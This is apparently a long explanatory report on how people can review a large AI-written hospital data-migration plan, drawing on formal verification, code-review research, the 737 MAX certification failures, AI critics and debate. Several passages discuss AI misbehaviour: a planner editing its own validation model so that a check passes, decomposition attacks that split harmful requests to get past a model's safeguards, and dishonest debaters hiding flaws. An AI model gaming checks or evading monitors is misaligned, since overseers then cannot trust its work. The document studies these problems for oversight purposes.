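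Most pairs of steps are still split between modules, though, just as they are split between reviewers when nine people share the plan. With 40 modules, 97.5% of pairs are split, and any conflict between the steps in those pairs has to be visible in the interfaces.

### From sound parts to a sound plan

Approving the modules justifies approving the plan only if four things are true:

1. Each module does what it promises, provided that it gets what it needs.
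2. For every need, either another module promises it or somebody has checked that it holds.
3. The promises don't support one another in a circle.
4. Together, the promises deliver the goal.

Because the modules don't depend on each other in a circle, at least one module depends only on facts that somebody has checked, so its promise holds. Some other module then depends only on checked facts and promises already shown to hold, so its promise holds too. After at most 40 rounds, every promise holds, and the goal follows from the fourth premise.

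The first premise has to hold for all 40 modules. If each module's reviewer has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 are right is only 67%. For a 95% chance, each reviewer would have to be right about 99.87% of the time. The premise also requires each module to keep its promise whatever the other modules do in the meantime. For example, one module might copy every allergy list by Friday, as promised, and another might delete some of them on Saturday as duplicates. An interface should therefore state how long each promise lasts and what the module is allowed to change.

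The reviewer's eight hours are most useful when spent on the second premise. If each module lists five needs, there are 200 to match with promises or checked facts, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes at a minute each. If 19 modules need patient numbers to be unique and no module promises this, the reviewer will notice the gap and can ask for a check. But this method will miss any need that the planner overlooked, because no module will list it.

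Reviewers who each check only one module can miss a circular dependency between modules. For example, the cleaning module might guarantee that no duplicate patients will reach the new system, provided that the loading module rejects them, while the loading module guarantees the same thing, provided that the cleaning module has already removed them. Both reviewers can truthfully approve, although neither module removes any duplicates. Software can find such a circular dependency in well under a second if the interfaces are complete.

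To check the fourth premise, the reviewer has to start from the goal instead of the plan. Forty modules could each move their data perfectly without any of them guaranteeing that a night doctor can log in. If the goal includes "no patient comes to harm", someone has to translate that into guarantees that individual modules can meet. That translation is probably the least certain part of the argument.

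### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists developed a formal version of this argument, called *assume-guarantee reasoning*, to verify software. Jayadev Misra, Mani Chandy, Cliff Jones and Amir Pnueli laid much of its foundation in the early 1980s. A verification program may have to consider every state a system could reach, and the number of states multiplies when components run together. Two components with 1,000 states each can have a million combined states, and 40 such components can have 10^120, too many to check one by one. Checking each component alone, under an explicit assumption about its surroundings, is much easier.

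The simplest rule, with *M*₁ and *M*₂ as the components, is:

- *M*₁ guarantees *A* in any surroundings.
- *M*₂ guarantees *P* in any surroundings where *A* holds.
- Therefore *M*₁ and *M*₂ together guarantee *P*.

In the hospital plan, *M*₁ could be the module that builds the new laboratory feed, and *A* the statement that this feed works from noon on Sunday. *M*₂ could be the module that switches off the old feed after noon, and *P* the statement that at least one feed is always running. The person reviewing *M*₂ doesn't need to know how the new feed works, but somebody must establish that *M*₁ guarantees *A*. If *M*₁ specifies only that the new feed will be "installed", it doesn't guarantee *A*, and the argument for *P* has a gap.

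Choosing *A* takes some skill, because *M*₂ can't guarantee *P* if *A* is too weak, and *M*₁ can't satisfy *A* if it is too strong. An AI planner could propose the assumptions, leaving the reviewer to judge them.

The formal theory also shows that some circular dependencies are safe. Suppose two components both meet their guarantees at the start, and each meets its guarantee at the next step as long as the other has met its own so far. Then both guarantees hold at every later step. The cleaning and loading modules have no such starting point, because each relies on work that the other never does.

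A hospital module is harder to verify than a software component because it includes nurses, vendors and equipment that no program describes exactly. A reviewer can still use the method to work out what to require of each module, but a human judgement that a module does what it is supposed to do is much weaker than a proof.

### Where to cut

A plan is easier to review in parts if few steps in one part depend on steps in another. Engineers look for such divisions with a *design structure matrix*, which Donald Steward described in 1981. The matrix is a square table that lists the same steps down the side and along the top. A mark means that the step in that row depends on the step in that column.

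| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Export the records | | | | | | |
| 2. Check patient numbers | × | | | | | |
| 3. Load the records | × | × | | | | |
| 4. Connect the laboratory | | | | | | |
| 5. Test the new feed | | | × | × | | |
| 6. Switch off the old feed | | | | | × | |

Steps 1 to 3 form a records module, and steps 4 to 6 form a laboratory module. Testing the new feed requires loaded records, and this is the only one of the six dependencies that crosses between the modules. The hospital group might instead divide the steps by staff, with the two checks (steps 2 and 5) in a module for its testing team and the other four steps in a module for its technicians. Five of the six dependencies would then cross between modules.

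In this order, every mark is to the left of the diagonal, so each step depends only on earlier ones. If no order does this, some steps depend on each other in a circle. For a large plan, software can try many orders and groupings and look for ones that leave few marks outside the blocks. If each of the 4,000 steps depended on three others and the planner assigned steps to modules at random, about 11,700 of the 12,000 dependencies would cross module boundaries.

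An empty cell can mean that two steps are independent or that nobody considered whether they are. The hospital group could compare the planner's table with one made from system logs, which show which databases each program actually reads and writes. Shared resources need their own rows and columns. Two modules that both use the same network link on Saturday night might not depend on each other directly, but a table that included the link would show that both need it.

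### The breakdown a planner should supply

Planning researchers call a plan with levels a *hierarchical task network*, or HTN. It starts with high-level tasks, such as "move the laboratory". *Methods* replace each task with smaller ones until all that remains is steps someone can carry out. A reviewer who receives only the 4,000 steps at the lowest level may want to know whether they carry out the high-level task by permitted methods.

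This question is hard even for a computer. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that it is NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm a correct answer to such a problem once it is given one, but nobody knows a method that finds the answer quickly in every case. Checking an ordinary plan without levels is easy by comparison, since the computer only has to go through the steps in order and check that each is possible and that the last one reaches the goal.

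The proof disguises a known hard puzzle as a plan. Imagine a building in which six corridors connect five junctions, and ask whether guards at three junctions could watch every corridor. The list of steps contains 30 visits, six to each junction. The high-level task has three parts:

1. For each of the six corridors, visit the junction at one end.
2. Choose two junctions to leave unguarded, and visit each of them six times.
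3. Make 12 more visits to any junctions.

The second part uses up every visit to the two unguarded junctions, so the corridor visits must all go to the other three. The 30 visits therefore carry out the task only if three guards are enough. A fast way to check all such lists would also solve every guard puzzle quickly. Checking is hard because it requires working out which step serves which task, and it remains hard even when the steps have no conditions, the order doesn't matter and there are only two levels.

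Checking is easy if every method puts its parts in a fixed order, because the computer can then analyse the plan much as it would parse a sentence with a grammar. It is also easy if the planner supplies the breakdown. Höller, Wichlacz and colleagues report in *Compiling HTN Plan Verification Problems into HTN Planning Problems* that the organisers of a 2020 planning competition required a breakdown from every entrant for this reason. But a list of the methods used isn't enough on its own. Behnke and colleagues show that the problem can still be NP-complete if many steps have the same name and the checker must match them to tasks. If the hospital plan contains 40 steps called "compare the counts", each one needs a label showing which task it belongs to.

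These results describe the worst case, and ordinary plans are often easier to check. Höller and colleagues checked plans from the competition's software without using the breakdown. For problems with a fixed order, their best method confirmed 10,881 of 10,961 valid plans and rejected 1,364 of 1,406 invalid ones, taking no more than ten minutes per plan. The invalid plans contained real mistakes made by early versions of the planning programs, not by language models.

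The researchers then removed the conditions on when each method may be used, because some older checkers couldn't handle them. Without these conditions, 343 of the 1,406 invalid plans became valid. A hospital planner might have a quick copying method that is safe only when patient numbers don't clash. A checker given the method but not its condition would pass the plan that merges two patients' records.

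The planner should also put the steps in a definite order, or at least limit how many sequences of steps can run in parallel. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) finds that such a limit keeps checking manageable. Two parallel sequences of 2,000 steps each have about four million possible combinations of progress, while 40 sequences of 100 steps each have about 10^80.

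So the hospital group should ask for every level of the breakdown, a label on each step, the conditions for each method and an order of execution. The planner can provide these with little extra work if it produces them while planning, although Höller and colleagues note that some programs transform the problem first, which makes the breakdown hard to recover. The reviewer then has less to read, because a method that produces 40 copying sequences needs only one careful reading. But the computer confirms only that the steps follow the methods, so a plan can pass even if the method for moving the laboratory doesn't include a test of the new feed.

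### Experiments on dividing up judgement

Splitting material for a single reader seems to help less than one might hope. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase et al., 2018), 28 developers and students reviewed about 100 lines of changed code with three planted defects. Half received the code as one combined change, and half received it as two changes, one reorganising existing code and the other adding a feature.

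The group with the combined change found 20 defects and the group with separate changes found 17, out of a possible 42 in each case. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in review time and understanding. But the group with the combined change raised six false alarms and the other group raised only one, a statistically significant difference. Fewer false alarms would help in the hospital, where each could mean a call to the laboratory. The experiment was small, though, and both versions took only about 15 minutes to read, so we can't infer much from it about a plan that nobody could read without dividing it.

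The research organisation Ought tested a more radical division. Under its idea of *factored cognition*, many people might solve a large problem together if each worked on a small piece with very little context. In an experiment it published in January 2020, participants judged short arguments about film reviews, each seeing one step of an argument without the review or the other steps. Together they could identify some invalid arguments, because an argument for a false claim often contained an implausible step. But they disagreed a lot about individual steps, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with one to five steps.

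OpenAI used a similar division in 2021 to train a model to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. People could judge each of these small tasks without having read the whole book. The final summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written summaries for only about 5% of the books. Many read more like a list of events than a story. Someone who checks the summary of each passage for accuracy may not notice that the final summary fails to connect the events.

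Newer models can divide some kinds of work very reliably. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab had language models solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving discs between pegs, in more than a million moves without an error. Each call chose a single move from the current position, and calls were repeated until one answer led by enough votes. This is strong evidence that small errors don't have to accumulate. But the researchers gave the models the correct strategy, so the third and fourth premises were never in doubt, and each move had one right answer that a model could work out from the information it was given. The hospital plan has neither a strategy known to be correct nor steps with a single right answer that a model could work out this way.

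Another successor divides judgement by expertise. In 2025, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama considered questions that no single specialist can answer but for which each specialist can rule something out, as when a cardiologist says that an illness isn't a heart problem. Suppose each question has ten possible answers and the specialist rules out one of the nine wrong ones at random. If an AI system chose the ruled-out answer 4% of the time, it is probably wrong about 9 × 4% = 36% of the time. The hospital group could learn something similar about a planner's record from specialists who each recognise only one kind of bad plan, but not whether this particular plan is sound.

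There is little evidence that editable breakdowns help people find errors. In a 2024 experiment with 18 people, Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared an ordinary AI chat for data analysis with two tools that broke the task into editable assumptions, plans and code. People felt more in control with the breakdowns and found it easier to correct and verify the work. But people who feel more able to find errors don't necessarily find them. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, most participants who could edit the faulty currency plan didn't repair it.

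### Flaws that no single part contains

If 40 modules each make a patient's record unavailable for 30 seconds, one after another, the record is unavailable for 20 minutes, twice the limit in the hospital group's specification. Similarly, 40 modules that each use 5% of a network link at the same time need twice its capacity. A reviewer could examine all 780 pairs of modules without finding either problem, because no single step is bad and no two particular modules conflict.

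Permissions that seem harmless separately can also be harmful together. One module might copy patients' birth dates to a test server, another their postcodes and a third their diagnoses. None of the three files would contain names, but someone with all of them could identify many patients. A hostile user can exploit this by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues found that such attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against OpenAI's GPT-4o. A small monitoring model stopped 93% of them by judging each new request together with the earlier ones, which a reviewer who sees only one module cannot do.

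Other flaws appear only when a reader combines distant passages. Software researchers call a defect *delocalised* if the information needed to recognise it is spread across a program. In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood found that many of the defects reviewers had trouble finding were delocalised. In their study, 47 students reviewed code containing 20 known defects. On average, the students found about 76% of the defects recognisable in one place and 51% of the delocalised ones, two of which nobody found. With only 20 defects, some of this gap could be due to chance.

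The same researchers then tried a remedy that resembles writing an interface. In an experiment with 64 students, some read the code in order of its dependencies and wrote a short description of each part, so that later readers could use the description instead of the code. They found about as many defects on average as students who read however they liked, including some that everyone in the other group missed. In a third experiment, with 69 students and 14 defects, students with a checklist found 7.3 defects on average, those who wrote descriptions found 6.2, and those who traced how the program would handle a user's request found 5.7. Those who wrote descriptions seemed to do best on delocalised defects, but there was one defect that no student in any group found.

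Reading for connections also demands a good memory. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli measured the *working memory* of 50 people, mostly professional developers. Working memory is how much someone can keep in mind while doing something else. People with more working memory tended to be better at finding delocalised defects, but it had almost no relationship to how well they found other defects. The researchers also confirmed that reviews work better on small changes. This supports cutting a plan into small modules, but a reviewer looking for connections between them still has to remember a great deal.

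Choosing a reading method for plans on this evidence would be rash. In *Empirical Investigations Supporting an Extensible, Theoretical Approach to Understanding Software Inspections*, Cooper (2010) points out that experiments on inspection have produced apparently contradictory results and that no theory reconciles them. The evidence that delocalised flaws are hard to find is stronger than the evidence that any particular method solves the problem.

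### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a newer version of an airliner that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. The size and position of its engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make it handle like earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The German broadcaster DW reported that investigators suspected MCAS had pushed the noses down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft were about to stall.

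The FAA asked an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine how the agency had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (JATR, 2019) describes a review in parts that went wrong. Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted. It had spread its safety analyses across several documents and reused parts of the previous 737's analyses without examining closely enough whether they still applied.

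Boeing and the FAA had nevertheless followed the main procedure for modified aircraft. That procedure requires a manufacturer to reassess the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect, but not every interaction across the aircraft. The team concluded that the procedure worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects.

MCAS also changed after its review. Boeing first designed it for certain turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests. Boeing did not update the safety assessment because it considered high speed the critical case. The approved analysis therefore described an earlier version of the software than the certified aircraft used. The equivalent in the hospital would be approving a module that copies records and then letting the planner add deletion to it.

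Several parts of the design depended on the same resource, the pilots. Boeing assumed that they would promptly correct any unwanted movement by MCAS. But the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS would also cause other warnings and distractions in the cockpit, and Boeing's analysis of a false activation didn't adequately account for them. Boeing also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, since the pilots would restore the aircraft's balance after each. Both conclusions relied on the same assumption about the pilots, which Boeing had carried over from earlier aircraft without formally validating it for this one.

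Even when Boeing analyzed the whole aircraft, it considered only what it thought was the worst combination of failures in these sensors, in which one stopped working and the other gave false readings. It had already rated that case catastrophic, so it saw no need to update the analysis when it added MCAS. It never examined what would happen if just one sensor gave false readings. A hospital reviewer could make the same mistake by planning for a complete failure of the new system, which everyone would notice, and ignoring a partial failure that sends a few results to the wrong patients.

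The FAA was poorly placed to assess the parts together. Its office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while about 1,500 people at Boeing did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA at first retained approval of the MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to this group at Boeing. JATR believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible, but the team formed this view after two crashes, when it already knew which part of the design to examine.

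### A reviewer for the whole plan

The JATR team recommended that the FAA refuse descriptions that scatter one function across several documents. They also wanted manufacturers to have a safety group independent of the designers, with the authority to influence the design. A hospital group could likewise appoint someone who approves no module and is responsible only for what the modules do together. This person should be able to reject the plan even if all 40 modules have passed.

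Software can calculate the totals for this reviewer, such as downtime per patient, use of each network link, the hours each staff member must work, and the number of accounts that can delete records. The reviewer then decides whether they are acceptable. To find problems that don't appear in a total, the reviewer could follow a few patients through the whole plan, including one treated at two hospitals and one in surgery during the switchover. Following patients should supplement the matching of needs and promises, because the students who traced requests through a program didn't find more defects than the others.

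Appointing someone to review the whole plan doesn't guarantee that they will see all of it. Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot and test pilots to judge how changes fitted together, but JATR warned that this works only if the engineers have good information, and the scattered documents made that doubtful. If the hospital's modules all leave out the same need, the whole-plan reviewer will probably miss it too. The Florida bridge's independent reviewer modelled the entire finished structure but didn't analyse the joints. Some arguments also have flaws that nobody can locate by breaking them down, even when the conclusion is clearly false.

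The reviewer also cannot check totals that nobody thought to calculate. Module reviewers may become less careful if they expect a colleague to catch what they miss. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA appointed a board of independent experts to evaluate the redesigned system. A regulator can arrange such a review for one function after a disaster, but the hospital group would need one for an entire migration beforehand.

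In eight hours, the hospital's reviewer could spend 200 minutes matching the 200 needs, 80 minutes comparing the 40 modules' promises with the goal, and 200 minutes on totals and patients. That would leave no time to look inside any module, so the reviewer would have to rely on other people or programs for all 40 verdicts.

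## Delegated checking: validators, AI critics and debate

The hospital group probably can't spare 40 specialists for a morning, so software will have to check many of the modules. A *plan validator* runs the steps through a formal model of the hospital's systems. An *AI critic* reads the plan and reports the flaws it finds. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue about the plan before a human judge. The reviewer can't repeat any of this work and has to trust something different in each case.

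| Check | What the reviewer has to trust |
|---|---|
| Validator | The formal model matches the real hospital |
| AI critic | The critic notices the flaws that matter and raises few false alarms |
| Debate | A debater who knows the plan is flawed can lead the judge to the flaw, and the judge can recognise it |

### Checking a plan against a model

Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox introduced VAL, a standard plan validator, in 2004. It reads models in PDDL, a language that planning researchers use. As *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) explains, a PDDL model lists the facts that are true at the start, the goal, and the possible actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before it can happen, and *effects*, which are the facts it changes. VAL then works through the plan, in a process that *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes:

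1. Start with the facts in the initial state.
2. Check that the next step's preconditions are all true. If one isn't, return an error.
3. Apply the step's effects, and move on to the next step.
4. After the last step, check that the goal is true.

Suppose part of the hospital plan has the three steps below. At the start, the only fact is "old records exist". The goal is "records in new system" and "old storage free".

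| Step | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy records | Old records exist | Records in new system |
| 2. Back up records | Old records exist | Backup made |
| 3. Delete old records | Records in new system, backup verified | Old storage free, old records gone |

Steps 1 and 2 pass. Step 3 fails because no earlier step makes "backup verified" true. The validator in *SCOPE* (2026), a planning system for AI agents, reports the failing step, the missing facts and the unmet parts of the goal. Here it would report that step 3 fails, "backup verified" is missing and "old storage free" is unmet. The planner could then add a step that makes "backup verified" true by restoring the backup on a test server and comparing the records.

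### When the model is wrong

Now suppose last week's backup left out one hospital's scans but finished without an error message, so the model's initial state already includes "backup verified". VAL finds every precondition satisfied and passes the original three steps. If the copy in step 1 turns out to be damaged, nobody can restore those scans. VAL worked correctly, because it checks the plan only against the model and not against the backup itself.

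Models of real organisations often contain errors like this. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013) warns that a model for an emergency response team may give the wrong number of responders or omit constraints that people take for granted. Language models can now write the formal model too. *NL2Plan* (2024) describes a system that does this and automatically checks the result for errors such as undefined terms. Those checks would accept a false "backup verified" in the initial state because it is correctly written.

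A missing precondition in a validator's model is much harder to notice than an unnecessary one. An unnecessary precondition makes the validator reject a sound plan, which somebody will probably investigate, whereas a missing one lets flawed plans through without warning.

If the same AI system writes both the plan and the model, it can also remove the error at step 3 by adding "backup verified" to the effects of step 2. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, because the edit clears the error just as well as a real test would. The hospital group should therefore have someone else approve the model and then prevent the planner from changing it.

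Approving the model might take less time than approving the plan. If the plan's 4,000 steps use only 60 kinds of action, each with three preconditions and two effects, the reviewer has to read 300 entries, which takes five hours at a minute each. The initial state may be much longer, but software could fill in most of it from the live systems. For example, a program could record "backup verified" only after a successful test restore.

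### Why a checked proof is worth more than a validated plan

Mathematicians can rely on proofs they have never read. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a computer checks every line. To use the result, they have to understand the statement and its definitions and trust the checking program, however long the proof is. They could still misread the statement or formalise the wrong one. But the statement is usually short, and changes in the world, such as moving a server, don't make a mathematical definition inaccurate.

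Validating a plan produces a proof that the plan is valid. In *Actions You Can Handle* (2021), a computer constructs this proof explicitly from two rules. A plan with no steps left is valid if the goal is true. Any other plan is valid if the preconditions of its next step are true and the rest of the plan is valid once that step has taken effect. For the hospital plan, the computer would apply the second rule 4,000 times and the first rule once.

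The proof shows only that these steps reach the goal if the model is accurate. Unlike a mathematical proof, which rests on a few axioms that most mathematicians accept, this one assumes hundreds of claims about the hospital's databases, vendors and nurses. It gives no evidence for those claims, and some of them may stop being true before the weekend.

*Actions You Can Handle* points out that a model lists only minimal preconditions and effects, while the plan runs in a world with many more facts. Most of those extra facts are harmless, such as a new printer on the ward. But if deleting the old records also breaks the pharmacy's nightly report, and the model omits that effect, the validator can't account for it.

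### What AI critics miss

A language model might mention the pharmacy report even if no formal model includes it. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested AI critics on *instruction files*, which set out how coding agents should behave in a software project. Like most plans, these files are written in ordinary prose, and no test can settle whether a sentence in one is true, necessary or complete.

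The researchers collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised about changes to such files and that later checks supported. They asked three coding agents, each with access to the whole project, to review the same changes. OpenCode raised 3.9% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%.

The most common human concern was that something was missing, and the best agent raised only 27 of those 648 concerns. None of the agents raised any of the 38 concerns about files, commands or practices that had never existed. Their best rates, around 7%, were for problems they could check against the project, such as commands that wouldn't run. Many of the concerns the agents missed mattered to the files' authors, who later acted on 71% of those with a known outcome.

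Some AI reviews were worse than no review. OpenCode praised one instruction file for its correct folder structure, although the file referred to a folder that didn't exist. On real projects, 39.5% of AI review comments summarised the change without judging it. A hospital reviewer who received such a summary could easily take it as evidence that the AI had checked the plan.

These percentages don't show how much worse the agents were than a typical person. A second human reviewer would also have missed many of the concerns. The Lucent reviewers, for example, found almost entirely different defects in the same code. The agents also got no credit for valid concerns that the human reviewers had missed. Codex's reviews seem cursory, since a third of them were shorter than 600 characters. The tests used models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger ones have appeared since.

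AI critics do better on code. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark in which individual tools found 20% to 32% of human concerns, and another in which the best tool scored 73% to 77%. The difference suggests that scores depend heavily on the choice of test.

### Critics with narrower jobs

Critics may also find more errors when each has a specific question to answer. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested several AI judges with separate jobs, such as assessing whether an agent's plan was good or whether the agent had followed it. The judges reviewed records of agents doing research tasks, in which experts had marked 281 errors. Together, the specialised judges found 95% of the errors, compared with 55% for a single general judge.

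The hospital's critic would have a harder job, because these records showed what the agents had already done. An error message or a failed search can reveal a flaw that nobody would notice in the plan. The judge of plan quality found 52% of the relevant errors with manually written instructions and 76% after software improved them. Those figures are probably more relevant here than the 95%, which also ignores false alarms. Several judges have more chances to raise a false alarm than one judge does. Most of the researchers work at Snowflake, which has its own data-analysis agent.

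### Judging a proposal and testing it

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a broader kind of judgement by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 proposal pairs in which one researcher was confident and gave the two proposals clearly different scores.

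Other researchers' scores agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model was clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

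Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite a warning in their instructions. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. A critic with the same bias might favour a hospital plan that repeats the wording of the request.

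The experts' preferences aren't a perfect standard, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. Before the discussions, and without selecting for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Baig and colleagues deliberately chose pairs on which people were likely to agree. AI judgements of whether research ideas are new also seem fragile. According to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, small changes to the evaluation setup can produce very different verdicts.

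Models do much better when they can try things out. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments on fixed research problems while another AI system ran them and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, although the confidence interval for this ratio was wide. So the hospital group would probably learn more from a critic that can run part of the migration on copied records than from one that only reads the plan.

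### When critics help people, and what false alarms cost

Even an unreliable AI critic can draw a person's attention to real flaws. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people reviewing summaries identified about 50% more flaws when they could see a model's criticisms. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic that found more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

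In that study, people helped mainly by removing false alarms, whereas Anthropic's testers added almost nothing to the classifier when they judged dangerous commands. The code reviewers could study each report, while the testers were trying to finish another task.

A critic's *precision* is the share of its reports that describe real flaws. Yang and colleagues cite a code benchmark in which precision was close to 5% when tools found most of the flaws, and an industrial tool with a precision of about 75%. Suppose a critic finds ten real flaws in the hospital plan, and the reviewer needs two minutes to examine each report. At 5% precision, the reviewer would spend six hours and 40 minutes examining 200 reports, compared with less than half an hour for about 13 reports at 75%.

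After many false alarms, the reviewer could also start dismissing reports, including correct ones. The hospital group could reduce this risk by requiring evidence with every report. A report such as "Patient numbers may clash" could take an hour to investigate, but if the critic names two real patients who share a number, a database administrator can confirm the problem in a minute.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

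If one critic misses too many flaws, adding a second helps more the less often both miss the same ones, as with human reviewers. Suppose two critics each miss 20% of serious flaws. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% if their misses are independent, 10% if the second misses half of what the first missed, and 20% if they miss exactly the same flaws.

In the Bayes example, 80% of plans were sound before any review. If neither checker ever rejects a sound plan, a pass from the first raises the probability that a plan is sound to about 95%. A pass from the second raises it to 99% if the two checkers are independent, but leaves it at 95% if they have identical blind spots.

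Adding still more checkers doesn't solve this. Suppose that 5% of flaws are invisible to every AI checker and each checker independently misses about 16% of the rest, so it still misses 20% overall. Two checkers would miss about 7% of flaws, and ten would miss just over 5%.

The three agents that Yang and colleagues tested show some of this overlap. Together they raised 132 of the 1,912 concerns, or 6.9%. Going by the published totals, 27 of those concerns were raised by more than one agent, when we would expect only about four if the agents' successes were independent. Some concerns were evidently easier for all of them to find, and all three missed the great majority.

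Yang and colleagues also describe two models making the same mistake. A person had confirmed that Java 21 was the current long-term support version of Java, but Codex and Claude Code both gave Java 25. The researchers call this an invention, though Java 25 did become the long-term support version in September 2025, so the models may have applied newer facts to an old file. Either way, asking a second model would have made the wrong answer for that file look more certain.

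Checkers are likely to share errors if they use the same model, learned from similar data or read the same documents, so a count of duplicate patient numbers is a more independent check than a second AI critic. To measure the overlap, the hospital group could give two checkers the same 50 seeded flaws. If each misses ten and their errors are independent, they should have about two misses in common. If they miss the same eight, the second checker has caught only two of the ten flaws that the first missed.

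### Debate and the disputed branch

In a debate, a second AI system answers the critic's objections, including false alarms that might otherwise go unanswered. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The debaters narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it.

In the hospital, a debate might go as follows:

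1. The planner claims that every blood result will reach a doctor during the switchover.
2. The critic objects that results from the intensive care analysers will be lost.
3. The planner replies that the new feed carries those results.
4. The critic answers that the analysers send an older message format, which the new feed rejects.
5. The judge looks up which format the analysers send.

The judge checks one fact and doesn't have to read the rest of the plan. If each round halves the disputed part of a 4,000-step plan, 12 rounds are enough to reach a single step, because 2^12 is 4,096. A debater who knows which step is fatal can direct the judge to it, while a reviewer picking one step at random would have a 1 in 4,000 chance of choosing it.

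Early evidence from people was encouraging. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they couldn't read. They answered 60% correctly without help and 88% after following a debate between two AI systems. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that another study found smaller benefits in mathematics, coding and logic. We would expect this if debate helps mainly by showing judges evidence they couldn't otherwise see. The hospital's reviewer could open the plan, but lacks the time to find the right page.

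The benefit of debate may also depend on who judges it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two AI debaters had to defend opposite statements for three rounds, whatever they believed. As the title indicates, debate helped human judges correct themselves but did not help weaker AI judges do so. A hospital group that used a small model as the judge to save time could lose much of the benefit.

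### Flaws that neither side can locate

Debate works less well if the critic knows that a plan is flawed but can't find the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. Their team had solved several earlier problems. For example, to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording, the rules let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the argument had continued. But dishonest debaters could still build long arguments that contained a fatal error nobody could locate, which is known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

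Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is much harder. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it, and is therefore prime. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell would soon find a factor by repeatedly halving the range.

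A debater can build a similar argument in ordinary language by choosing many plausible claims that would support the desired conclusion and assuming they are all true. Some of the claims will probably be false, but the debater doesn't need to know which ones. An honest argument can look almost the same to a judge who checks steps at random, because all of its steps are correct and so are nearly all of the dishonest argument's steps.

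The hospital plan could easily produce this stalemate. A critic might say that a plan of 4,000 interdependent steps almost certainly contains a serious flaw, and the planner might reply that it doesn't. Both claims are plausible, and the judge has no specific part of the plan to examine. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it remains correct unless many steps are wrong, and the same limit applies to spot-checks of the plan.

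### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. One AI system, the *prover*, defends an answer. The other, the *estimator*, only has to give sensible probabilities:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
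3. The prover chooses one of them to examine further, and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The debaters repeat this with the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. It can earn them in each round for inconsistencies between the estimator's successive probabilities, and in the last round for differences between the estimator's probability and the human judgement.

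Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover has to pick one, probably a true one, so the estimator's probability for that claim is off by only ten percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error falls to about one point. The prover gains very little, even though the estimator never finds the flaw.

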